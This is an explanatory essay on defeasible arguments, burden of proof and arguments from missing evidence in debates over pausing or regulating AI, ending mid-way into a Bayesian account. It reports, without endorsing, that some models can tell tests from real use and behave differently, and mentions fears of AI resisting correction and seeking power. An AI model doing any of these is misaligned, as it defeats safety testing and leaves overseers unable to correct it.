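# Defeasible arguments in AI risk debates: missing evidence, precaution and slippery slopes

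## What defeasible arguments are and why the AI debate depends on them

A defeasible argument is one whose premises support its conclusion but which new information can overturn without showing that any premise is false. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, and so is most reasoning about public policy, where people have to decide before the facts are known. Much of the dispute over whether to pause, regulate or speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on three kinds of defeasible argument. An argument from missing evidence concludes that a claim is false because there is no evidence for it, or true because there is no evidence against it. A precautionary argument calls for protection against a serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will come. A slippery-slope argument opposes a first step on the ground that it would lead to a period in which people lose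 control, and then to disaster. All three appear in lists of fallacies, the precautionary argument usually as an appeal to fear, but each can be a good argument. Telling the good ones from the bad requires a few concepts from the philosophy of argument.

### Deductive and defeasible arguments

Suppose two people are sitting in a windowless room. Jones, whom they both trust, comes in and tells them it is raining, and they conclude that it is.

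To make this reasoning deductive, they would need a very strong premise, that whenever Jones says it is raining, it is raining. If they then walked out into sunshine, they would have to give up either that premise or their belief that Jones said it was raining. But they actually rely on the weaker premise that Jones is reliable, together with the fact that Jones says it is raining. Sunshine would show that their conclusion was false, but they could keep both premises, because reliable people are sometimes wrong. The philosopher John Pollock, who gives the Jones example in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses this difference to distinguish the two kinds of argument. New information can force someone to withdraw the conclusion of a defeasible argument without withdrawing any of its premises, which is impossible with a deductive argument.

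According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Aristotle already recognised that practical life relies on generalisations that hold only for the most part. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail as one in exceptional circumstances. Computer scientists later took up defeasible reasoning because they needed programs that could assume nothing had changed unless told otherwise. They call its logic "nonmonotonic" because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in deductive logic.

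Anyone objecting to a defeasible argument about AI has to offer specific information that counts against the argument. Saying "you could be wrong" is not enough, because anyone who makes a defeasible argument has already conceded that its conclusion could be wrong.

### Two ways to defeat an argument

Pollock calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. The two people would have one if Smith, whom they trust as much as Jones, came in and said it was dry. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. If the two people learned that Jones had only heard water on the roof, and that a neighbour was hosing it at the time, they would lose their reason for thinking it was raining, though it might still be.

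Suppose a company tests a new AI model for dangerous behaviour, finds none, and concludes that the model will behave safely in public use. Records from the first week of use that showed the model doing what the tests looked for would rebut the conclusion. There is already an undercutting defeater in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts that the governments at the Bletchley AI summit commissioned. According to AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use and can change their behaviour to match. A model that behaves well only under test would then produce the same clean results as one that behaves well everywhere. This removes, or at least weakens, a reason for thinking the company's model safe, but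 it isn't a reason to think the model dangerous.

Arguments for danger face undercutting defeaters too. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online map of the debate, includes an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon to Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity's existence. Bostrom's argument combines the premise that machines will greatly surpass human intelligence with the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon suspect that "intelligence" means general ability in the first premise and only skill at reaching given goals in the second. If so, both premises could be true without supporting the conclusion. A possible reply is that the second premise holds on either meaning. If the reply works, it defeats the defeater and reinstates Bostrom's argument.

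Sometimes nothing breaks the tie between conflicting arguments. If Jones says rain, Smith says dry, and there is no other evidence, Pollock advises believing neither. The same map shows a similar deadlock over David Chalmers's premise that machines smarter than people would build machines smarter still. Critics reply with a "complexity brake", the idea that each further advance in intelligence is harder to make. Chalmers holds that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligence. The two claims conflict, and the map doesn't settle the dispute until someone examines the support for one of them.

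A person in a windowless room can easily suspend belief about whether it is raining, but when they go out they must either take an umbrella or leave it. Similarly, a government with no settled view of AI must still either let training go ahead or stop it.

### Presumption

People who must act without settled beliefs rely on presumptions, which are claims they provisionally accept or act on. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, trace the modern account to Archbishop Richard Whately, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a presumption "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". Whately added that this does not depend on how probable the claim is. For example, a jury that presumes a defendant innocent need not think innocence likely. The presumption determines who has the burden of proof, meaning who must make the case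 for a claim or lose the point.

Presumptions are therefore both useful and worth disputing. *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (Walton, 2008) summarises Edna Ullmann-Margalit's theory, which treats them as guides for decisions that must be made even though information is missing or conflicting. Whately also noticed that presumptions can conflict. A person who wants to abolish a restriction faces a presumption against change, but can answer that every restriction is an evil which its defenders ought to justify. In the AI debate, the presumption against restrictions counts against a ban on training, while the presumption against change counts against introducing a new class of machines. The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that outside institutions such as courts, nobody has the authority to decide which presumptions count. That objection seems right for the AI debate,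 so the parties have to argue for their presumptions along with everything else.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Defeasible arguments follow recurring patterns called argumentation schemes, each with premises and a conclusion containing variables to fill in. The philosopher Douglas Walton spent decades cataloguing them. In *Argumentation Schemes & Their Application in Argument Mining*, he gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who asks a passer-by the way to City Hall. The passer-by seems to know the city and says City Hall is twelve blocks east, so the visitor accepts this. The same scheme applies to any source in a position to know and to any subject. Walton described 29 schemes in 1996. The compendium he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 has 96, depending on how one counts the subtypes.

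Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard tests for arguments of that form. If they go unanswered, the argument's conclusion is suspended. An argument from expert opinion has six critical questions. How credible is the expert? Is the claim in the expert's own field? What exactly did the expert assert? Is the expert personally trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Is the assertion based on evidence? These questions come up often in the AI debate because both sides cite eminent researchers.

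In *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, Walton (2010) holds that the arguer must answer questions about the expert's credibility, field, wording and evidence as soon as somebody raises them. But a critic who suggests that the expert is dishonest, or that other experts disagree, must first give some evidence. Without such a limit, anyone could stall any argument by asking questions indefinitely.

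Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, values how closely the schemes match the way people really argue, but objects that Walton never systematically built them to lead to true beliefs and that many are fallacious by that standard. The objection has some force, because a scheme gives a critic questions to ask but no way to judge how probable the conclusion is once they are answered. The general rule inside each scheme, such as that experts are mostly right, also needs its own defence.

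### The argument from negative consequences

One scheme underlies a large part of the AI debate. Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, sets it out with one premise and three critical questions. In slightly plainer words:

- Premise: if someone does A, bad consequences will plausibly follow.
- Conclusion: nobody should do A.
- Question 1: how likely are these consequences?
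- Question 2: what evidence, if any, supports the claim that A would lead to them?
- Question 3: does A also have good consequences that ought to count?

A doctor uses the scheme when telling a patient to eat less salt because too much salt raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure is bad for the patient. Walton also quotes Aristotle on how easily both sides can use it. In Aristotle's example, nobody should seek education because it makes people envied, and everybody should seek it because it makes people wise. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on auditing the reasoning of AI agents, lists another useful question, which is whether an alternative with fewer drawbacks would avoid the harm.

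An exchange from September 2026 illustrates the scheme. The US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that such measures could make an AI takeover more likely. Patel's question challenges the step from goal to means. If the goal is safety, what would happen during a pause to bring it about? He can ask this without proving anything. His claim about takeover, however, is an argument from negative consequences, so he has to say how a halt would raise the risk, how likely that is and on what evidence. Sanders can reply that a halt would also lower the risk in other ways.

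The slippery-slope argument is a special case of the same scheme. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) explains that its distinguishing feature is a series of steps through a grey area in which the people taking them lose the ability to stop.

### Fallacious, weak and defeated arguments

An argument can be flawed without being a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. A weak argument that looks as weak as it is doesn't meet that definition. A false premise is a different fault, since the reasoning from it may still be correct.

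Walton and Gordon, in *Jumping to a Conclusion*, discuss a case that helps distinguish reasonable, weak and fallacious arguments. A competent security service searches a man's record thoroughly, finds no sign that he is spying for a foreign country, and concludes that he is not a spy. That argument is reasonable, but it can still fail, as it would have with Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who hid his work for the Soviet Union through most of his career. Philby's exposure defeats the conclusion about him without showing that it is bad reasoning to draw such a conclusion after a thorough search. If a clerk had only glanced through one folder and said the man was probably not a spy, the argument would have been weak, but harmless as long as the clerk admitted how little evidence the glance provided. Senator Joseph McCarthy committed the fallacy in the early 1950s when he treated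 the absence of anything in a file to disprove someone's Communist connections as proof that the person had them, which left the accused to prove a negative.

According to Walton (2011), in *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies*, defeasible reasoning becomes fallacious in three ways: reversing the burden of proof, refusing to retract a conclusion when one should, and refusing to let anything count against it. The last two are easy to find in arguments about technology. For example, a forecaster who argued in 2015, from the evidence of the day, that computers would not soon write useful programs from plain-English requests had a decent argument. Later events defeated it, and someone who still holds to its conclusion is no longer reasoning defeasibly.

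### The dispute over AI in outline

AI companies have made their models more capable largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. An AI pause would halt the training of systems more capable than the strongest existing ones, either for a time or indefinitely, but systems already in use could stay in use. Some people want to slow AI development without stopping it. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down their work.

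Supporters of a pause most fear that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which might pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. The worst outcomes they consider are human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, a danger usually called existential risk. Those who want scaling to continue expect new medicines, faster science and economic growth, so they think delay would also harm people. Some also worry about strategic competition. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), Donald Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

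Engineers can test most technologies until something breaks, but nobody can compare a world that pauses AI development with one that doesn't, and a full test of the extinction hypothesis might kill everyone. Smaller experiments are possible and informative, but their results may not hold in the wider world. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave among millions of users. Developers also cannot reliably predict which abilities will emerge in training. Waiting for better evidence is risky too, since it often comes only once a technology is in wide use. So people on every side argue from the evidence they have, and better evidence could overturn their conclusions.

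All three patterns appear in the recent debate. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report found "still little evidence" of large-scale manipulation of the public through AI-generated text, images or video. A reader who concludes from this that no such manipulation is happening is arguing from missing evidence. The researcher Katja Grace (2026) makes a precautionary argument in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writing that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating here". The slippery slope argument comes from a panel in November 2026, at which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The technology founder Max Hodak replied that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance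 state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

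## Working out what is claimed and who must prove it

Hodak warned about the surveillance needed to enforce a ban on AI training, but Hendrycks had called for a narrower pause. Perhaps Hodak thinks enforcing the pause would take just as much surveillance. If so, his argument depends on that unstated premise, which is probably the one most worth arguing about. If not, he was attacking a proposal that Hendrycks hadn't made.

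Assessing a defeasible argument starts with reconstructing it, which means writing out its conclusion and all its premises, including any the speaker left unsaid. The next step is to decide who has the burden of proof.

### Reconstructing an argument

An argument's conclusion may be a belief or a proposal for action. "AI could cause human extinction" is a belief, and "companies should stop training larger models" is a proposal. People often give evidence for the belief and treat the proposal as established. But the proposal also requires showing that stopping would reduce the danger, that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and that no option with smaller drawbacks would work as well.

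When an argument is missing a premise, a fair critic supplies one that the speaker would accept and that makes the argument as good as it can be. In the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a moratorium on AI research and put the burden of proof on its advocates, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A fair critic would supply the premise that a new technology should go ahead unless someone shows that it differs in some important way from the ones nobody paused. An opponent could then respond by showing that AI differs in such a way. A hostile critic could instead supply the premise that all technologies deserve the same treatment, and then refute it by mentioning nuclear weapons, which are not a counterexample to the fairer premise.

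A reconstruction should also show whether the premises support the conclusion together or separately. Belrose objects that governments are unlikely to achieve a worldwide pause and, separately, that enforcing one would increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Proving that a treaty is feasible would answer only the first objection.

Someone attacks a straw man when they attack a weaker or more extreme claim than the one their opponent made. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. The supporter of a pause explains that both the United States and China would slow the training of new models, and that people could keep using existing ones. The opponent replies that China would race ahead while America paused.

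Other cases are harder to judge. A commenter on Belrose's essay accused it of attacking a straw man, saying that serious advocates wanted a pause only as part of a wider system of regulation. The commenter added that one well-known advocate might hold something closer to the view under attack. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow it, and asked whether it is really a straw man to disagree about what a policy would lead to. Belrose has a point, because a critic may describe a proposal accurately and then predict that governments will adopt a worse version of it. But the critic has to present this as a prediction and give evidence for it, as Belrose did by separating the ideal pause from the one governments would be most likely to adopt.

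### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In late 2026 Alexander himself was accused of attacking a straw man. His essay *Against SURA* criticises a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which refers to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By that definition, SURA's supporters believe that companies that take alignment seriously have a duty to stop unilaterally, that employees of those companies should quit whatever their role, and that countries that take alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. They believe this even if everybody else keeps racing, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

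Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander but first tries to summarise his case in terms that Alexander's own side would accept, an exercise sometimes called an ideological Turing test. Shortened, the argument runs:

1. A worldwide pause, which Alexander calls Plan A, would be best and is worth working for, but it probably won't happen.
2. If it doesn't, humanity's chances depend largely on how well things go without one, which Alexander calls Plan C.
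3. Unilateral stops and resignations reduce the chances of success under Plan C.
4. They also make a worldwide pause less likely.
5. So people who worry about AI should not make unilateral stops their strategy.

Laid out like this, the argument shows where the disagreement is. Mowshowitz accepts that a worldwide pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. The dispute is over the third and fourth steps. Mowshowitz thinks that resignations raise the alarm, and that moderate versions of the strategy would probably help even without a worldwide pause, though he is unsure. The economics writer Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, defends the third step. Precautions such as extra monitoring or delay cost money and time, and a company can afford them only while it has a lead. If the leaders stopped now, Decker argues, the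 companies behind would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says that this had no influence on it.)

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) objects that these arguments defeat only a weak version of a unilateral pause, and adds that Alexander admits this deep in his essay. In Irving's stronger version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and adapts the definition as others join. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

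Alexander says openly what he is attacking, and his essay is a legitimate answer to anyone who thinks companies must stop permanently whatever the others do. The straw man charge is fair if readers take the essay as an answer to unilateral pauses in general. His definition excludes Irving's version, since a company that will resume training does have a plan for what happens if the race continues.

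The argument about losing a lead still applies to Irving's version, but much less strongly. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest careless competitor. If it stops indefinitely, it loses the whole lead in nine months. If it stops for three months and then resumes, it keeps about six. Whether those three months are worth giving up depends on how likely the others are to join, and on whether the company would notice in time that they weren't joining. Alexander prefers that companies agree to pause only if others do. Irving raises a related objection to this: such a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, and Irving doubts that companies tend to do that. The same doubt seems to apply to Irving's own plan when the company must decide whether to resume.

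Alexander's critics also had to state his position carefully. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik (2026) describes Plan C as one in which companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together and work on making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Vitalik says this is in practice the same plan as that of people who simply want their own side to win. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on a pause. A reader of Vitalik's description could easily conclude that Alexander most wants to race. But the open question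 between them is what to do if bargaining fails, and a reconstruction of the dispute can't capture that question if it leaves out the bargaining.

### Four grounds for placing the burden

The AI debate has no judge to assign the burden of proof, so each side argues that the other bears it. Most of these arguments are based on the status quo, who creates the risk, who holds the evidence, or which mistake would be worse.

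Belrose's argument appeals to the status quo. It seems persuasive if AI is like spreadsheets or social networks, which companies launched without asking permission, but much weaker if AI is like medicines or passenger aircraft, which nobody may sell until a regulator approves them. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about which comparison is right.

Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, writing that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". This principle is attractive where the danger falls on people who never agreed to it, but it can't apply until somebody gives a reason to think there is a danger. Otherwise, critics could shift the burden simply by imagining a disaster. The principle also applies to more than one side. Belrose claims that a pause would limit alignment researchers to weak models, make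 a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and push research underground or into countries with looser rules. If there is good evidence for any of this, advocates of a pause also create risks for other people and must justify doing so.

AI companies hold much of the evidence, including the models, the training records and the results of unpublished tests. Courts sometimes place a burden on whichever party has better access to the facts, and here that seems a good reason to make companies hand over what they know. It is a weaker reason to rule against a company when nobody, inside or outside it, knows the answer. The companies also have no special knowledge of some disputed facts, such as whether the Chinese government would honour a treaty.

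People who argue from how harmful a mistake would be disagree about which mistake is worse. Katja Grace thinks that under-regulation is far more dangerous than over-regulation, and that a halt would be easy to reverse. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably end the investment boom behind recent progress, and that restarting would be hard. wolajacy also considers never developing superintelligence a worse fate than a moderate existential risk.

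It makes more sense to assign the burden of proof separately for each disputed claim, since none of these grounds settles it for the whole debate. A company that says its model is safe should support that claim with the records it holds, and an advocate who says that a pause in one country would lead others to pause should support that claim.

### How much proof to ask for

A burden of proof means little without a standard of proof, which is how strong a case must be to meet the burden. People often introduce a standard along with the burden without pointing it out. Belrose asks advocates of a moratorium to show that its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks. Someone could agree that advocates should make the case but think they need only show that the benefits are probably larger.

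A 2023 proposal about safety testing shows how much the standard matters. It challenged the assumption that a model is safe if outside testers find nothing wrong with it, which leaves the testers to prove danger. Developers would instead have to provide evidence of safety, and a government body would review it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about new drugs. The proposal mentioned evidence that would show safety beyond reasonable doubt, but said nobody yet had concrete answers about what that evidence would be.

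One critic replied that the proposal therefore amounted to a ban on AI development. The critic expected that if regulators relaxed it enough to let some models through, they would ask for the wrong things. They might demand a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or proof of a narrow claim, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. Another commenter suggested speaking of a "burden of evidence", which a company might meet by reporting how hard it had tried to make the model misbehave and what it had found. Others pointed out that the FDA has sometimes kept safe and effective medicines from patients.

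The critic has a strong objection to the standard of proof, but a developer can have the burden of proof without having to prove safety conclusively. Regulators could ask for specified tests, an explanation of how the training discourages deception, and an account of what would happen if the tests had missed something. Supporters of the proposal could also reply that if nobody can give even moderately good evidence that a system is safe, that is worth knowing before its release. They would still have to say what evidence would be enough because, as Matthew Barnett has argued, a standard that no company can meet would prolong any pause.

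### A threshold from the costs of error

How strong the case for restraint must be depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose an activity is either dangerous, with probability p, or harmless. A government can make the mistake of restraining it when it is harmless or permitting it when it is dangerous.

If the government restrains the activity, it makes a mistake only when the activity is harmless, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × the cost of wrongly restraining. If it permits the activity, the expected cost of error is p × the cost of wrongly permitting. Restraint is the better choice when permitting has the higher expected cost:

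p × cost of wrongly permitting > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly restraining

Rearranging gives the threshold p*, the probability of danger above which restraint is worthwhile:

p* = cost of wrongly restraining / (cost of wrongly restraining + cost of wrongly permitting)

If wrongly restraining carries a loss of 1 and wrongly permitting a loss of 19, p* is 1/20, or 5%. At that probability, both choices have an expected loss of 0.95. If each mistake carries a loss of 1, p* is 1/2, or 50%. So a person with the same 10% estimate of danger in both cases should favour restraint in the first and oppose it in the second.

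The same formula explains why criminal courts require so much proof. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%.

In the AI debate, the formula is most useful for identifying what people disagree about. Suppose that never building advanced AI would be as bad as the disaster it might cause, which is roughly the view in wolajacy's essay. If a pause were certain to become permanent, the two mistakes would be equally bad and the threshold would be 50%. If a pause had only a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and a temporary one did no harm, the expected harm from wrongly restraining AI would be a tenth of the harm from the disaster, and the threshold would fall to about 9%. So a large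 part of the disagreement between Grace and wolajacy is over whether a pause would ever end.

The threshold also depends on how well the restraint would work, because the cost of wrongly permitting includes only harm that restraint would have prevented. If a pause by one country would prevent half the harm, the cost of 19 falls to 9.5, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If it would prevent none, because less careful developers would build the same systems, the threshold is 100%. Alexander and Decker could therefore accept that the danger is well above 5% and still oppose a unilateral stop.

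When people agree on the probability of disaster, it hardly matters who has the burden of proof. A rule that restrains a model when critics show at least a 5% chance of disaster gives nearly the same results as a rule that permits it when the company shows a 95% chance of safety. The two rules differ when nobody can supply a convincing estimate. Training then goes ahead if the critics have the burden, and stops if the company has it. Some people would then give up on probabilities and use maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

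### Asking sceptics how humanity would survive

In most arguments about existential risk, those who are worried have to explain how AI could destroy humanity, and sceptics then call the explanation speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask sceptics to explain how humanity would survive, and say openly that this puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. A commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what might save it.

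Cappelen and colleagues find four main ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy it. Each of these survival stories faces its own difficulty. For example, a ban needs worldwide agreement even though each country gains by continuing the research, and it would have to last for thousands of years.

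Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance of success, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% estimates overconfident and conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

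That estimate measures something different from the 5% threshold, which it seems to meet almost exactly. It covers a few thousand years and counts as destruction either a drastic, lasting fall in population or a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. A government deciding whether to allow the next generation of models needs to know how much danger that decision would add. The estimate also depends on how many stories are on the list. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate estimate to about 3%, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that someone could add one.

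In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc finds premises missing from Cappelen and colleagues' case against the third story, in which the goals of powerful AI keep it from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will have goals that conflict with those of some humans. Svarc replies that this is already true of nation states, and that nobody would infer from it alone that nation states will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. But a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children doesn't therefore want as much of both as possible. To show that AI systems would destroy humanity, the argument needs the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best plan would be to seek power even if that meant destroying humanity. Svarc finds no defence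 of that premise in Cappelen and colleagues' paper.

Cappelen and colleagues claim to raise "significant challenges" without defining the phrase, so Svarc also has to work out what standard their argument is supposed to meet. Svarc suggests that a significant challenge should give people reason to lower their confidence in a survival story considerably and make the optimist's level of confidence unreasonable. Svarc concludes that the challenges to alignment fail to meet that standard. Svarc's objection is an undercutting defeater, so it gives no positive reason to think that alignment will succeed.

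Changing the question also doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. Svarc points out that the same framework could equally produce a list of "doom stories", by negating each survival story. Changing the question is useful because it makes sceptics state assumptions they usually leave unsaid. If they can't defend those assumptions, they aren't justified in being confident that humanity will survive, but it doesn't follow that humanity probably won't.

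### How laws assign the burden

A law can settle what happens when nobody has made a convincing case, which a debate leaves open. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, proposed such a rule. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden on those who want to build superintelligence and sets a high standard. Scientists can reach a consensus by examining evidence, but public support is a matter of consent, which people could reasonably withhold even from a perfectly safe technology. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

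Members of the US Congress have proposed weaker rules. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, there were three major proposals at the start of that month, and none had become law. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have the burden of proof, because the model would stay unreleased if the evidence were inconclusive. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could still block a dangerous model. The bill therefore seems to make release the default and leave the government to show why a model should not be released.

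The difference in practice could be smaller than it looks. If the regulator under the MONITOR Act approved any model that passed a short list of tests, developers would easily meet their burden of proof. A regulator under the FRONTIER Act could be stricter if it blocked models on slight evidence of danger.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which directly addresses the problem that the companies hold the evidence. It would also make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm other people. Such liability lets a company go ahead without first proving anything, but makes it pay if things go wrong. For most products that is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, because a court can judge what happened instead of relying on predictions. Liability gives much less protection against a disaster that would leave no court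 to hear the case, or one that would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

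## How to test an argument from missing evidence

Whether a regulator puts the burden of proof on critics or on a company, it still has to decide what to conclude when someone looks for danger and finds none. Such a search can be strong evidence that there is no danger, or no evidence at all, depending mostly on whether it would have found the danger if it had been there.

### From Locke to Walton

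In 1690 John Locke gave the name *argumentum ad ignorantiam* to a debating tactic in which one person demands that the other accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) points out that Locke didn't call this a fallacy and that his definition doesn't mention missing evidence. Locke objected that the tactic can silence people without teaching them anything, since a proof may be bad even if the listener can't think of a better one.

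Textbook writers later gave the name "argument from ignorance" to arguments from missing evidence, which they treated as mistakes in reasoning. *On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015) gives a pair of examples about silicone breast implants. One person argues that the implants are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe. Another argues that they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. Both premises could be true at once, but the conclusions contradict each other, so a lack of proof can't be enough to establish either one.

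Even so, people often argue from missing evidence without going wrong. In *Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings 2020), a traveller reads the timetable for the train from Belfast to Dublin, sees no mention of Newry, and tells a friend that the train doesn't stop there. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) used many such everyday cases, and notorious abuses such as the Salem witch trials, to work out when the argument is reasonable. Hinton wouldn't count every inference from a complete list as an argument from ignorance, because a person who has all the facts isn't ignorant of anything. But in most policy arguments, people have looked for evidence without being able to compile a complete list.

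### The scheme and its critical questions

In the version of the scheme that Walton published with Reed and Macagno in 2008, the main premise is that if the claim were true, people would know it. Hinton asks who would know it, and why. His own version has the premise that if the claim were true, it would be reasonable to expect reliable evidence of it to be available to us. It helps to mention the search as well:

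1. If the claim were true, a search of this kind would have shown it.
2. Someone made the search.
3. It showed nothing.
4. So the claim is presumably false.

Three critical questions test an argument of this form:

- How thorough was the search?
- Would it have detected the thing, if the thing was there?
- What standard applies, both to what counts as evidence and to how sure the conclusion has to be?

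In Tuzet's example of a thorough search, someone looks for Robert behind the door, under the bed and inside the wardrobe. If they don't find him, they have good evidence that he isn't in the room, but none about whether he is in the room next door. A person who hasn't looked for footprints in the snow doesn't know whether there are any, so they can't use the absence of footprints as evidence.

A thorough search can still be useless if the evidence isn't there to find. Reading the traveller's timetable more carefully won't help if it is out of date or has pages missing. Cummings lists some factors for judging whether a body of evidence is complete enough, such as how many people a substance has reached, how long they have used it, how many of them researchers studied, and whether those researchers had the right expertise. The size of the area searched matters too. In an exchange about the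 Loch Ness monster in Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance*, a reader mentions that people long denied the existence of large deep-sea squid for lack of undeniable evidence. Loch Ness is far smaller than the oceans and people have searched it much more, so finding no monster there is stronger evidence of absence than finding no squid in the oceans was.

The question about standards matters because "no evidence" often comes with a qualification. An official who reports "no convincing evidence" or "no scientific evidence" may have seen some evidence and judged it too weak. A critic should then ask what evidence the official left out and why.

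Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, tested whether ordinary people notice such differences. 879 adults read eight short accounts of public health questions, half of them real and half invented. In one, experts reviewed trials of an asthma drug on several thousand people and reported no evidence that it was unsafe. Participants then had to say whether the drug was safe. The table gives the share of participants who accepted the conclusion that a "no evidence" statement suggested.

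| | Exhaustive search | Limited search |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | 68.4% | 33% |
| Incomplete evidence | 16.6% | 10.3% |

People were right to be unimpressed by an exhaustive search of incomplete evidence, but their existing opinions probably also affected the results. One of the accounts in the "complete evidence, limited search" group was about genetically modified food, and only 17.6% accepted its conclusion, about half the group's average.

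### The Bayesian account

Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak arguments but have no structural flaw. A Bayesian account treats probabilities as degrees of belief and uses Bayes' theorem to revise them in light of new evidence. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) apply the same approach to other supposed fallacies, including begging the question, and hold that the strength of such arguments depends on their content.

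For a search for danger, the account needs three numbers. The prior, p, is the probability of danger before the search. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the search finds something if the danger is real. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it appears to find something when there is no danger. Then:

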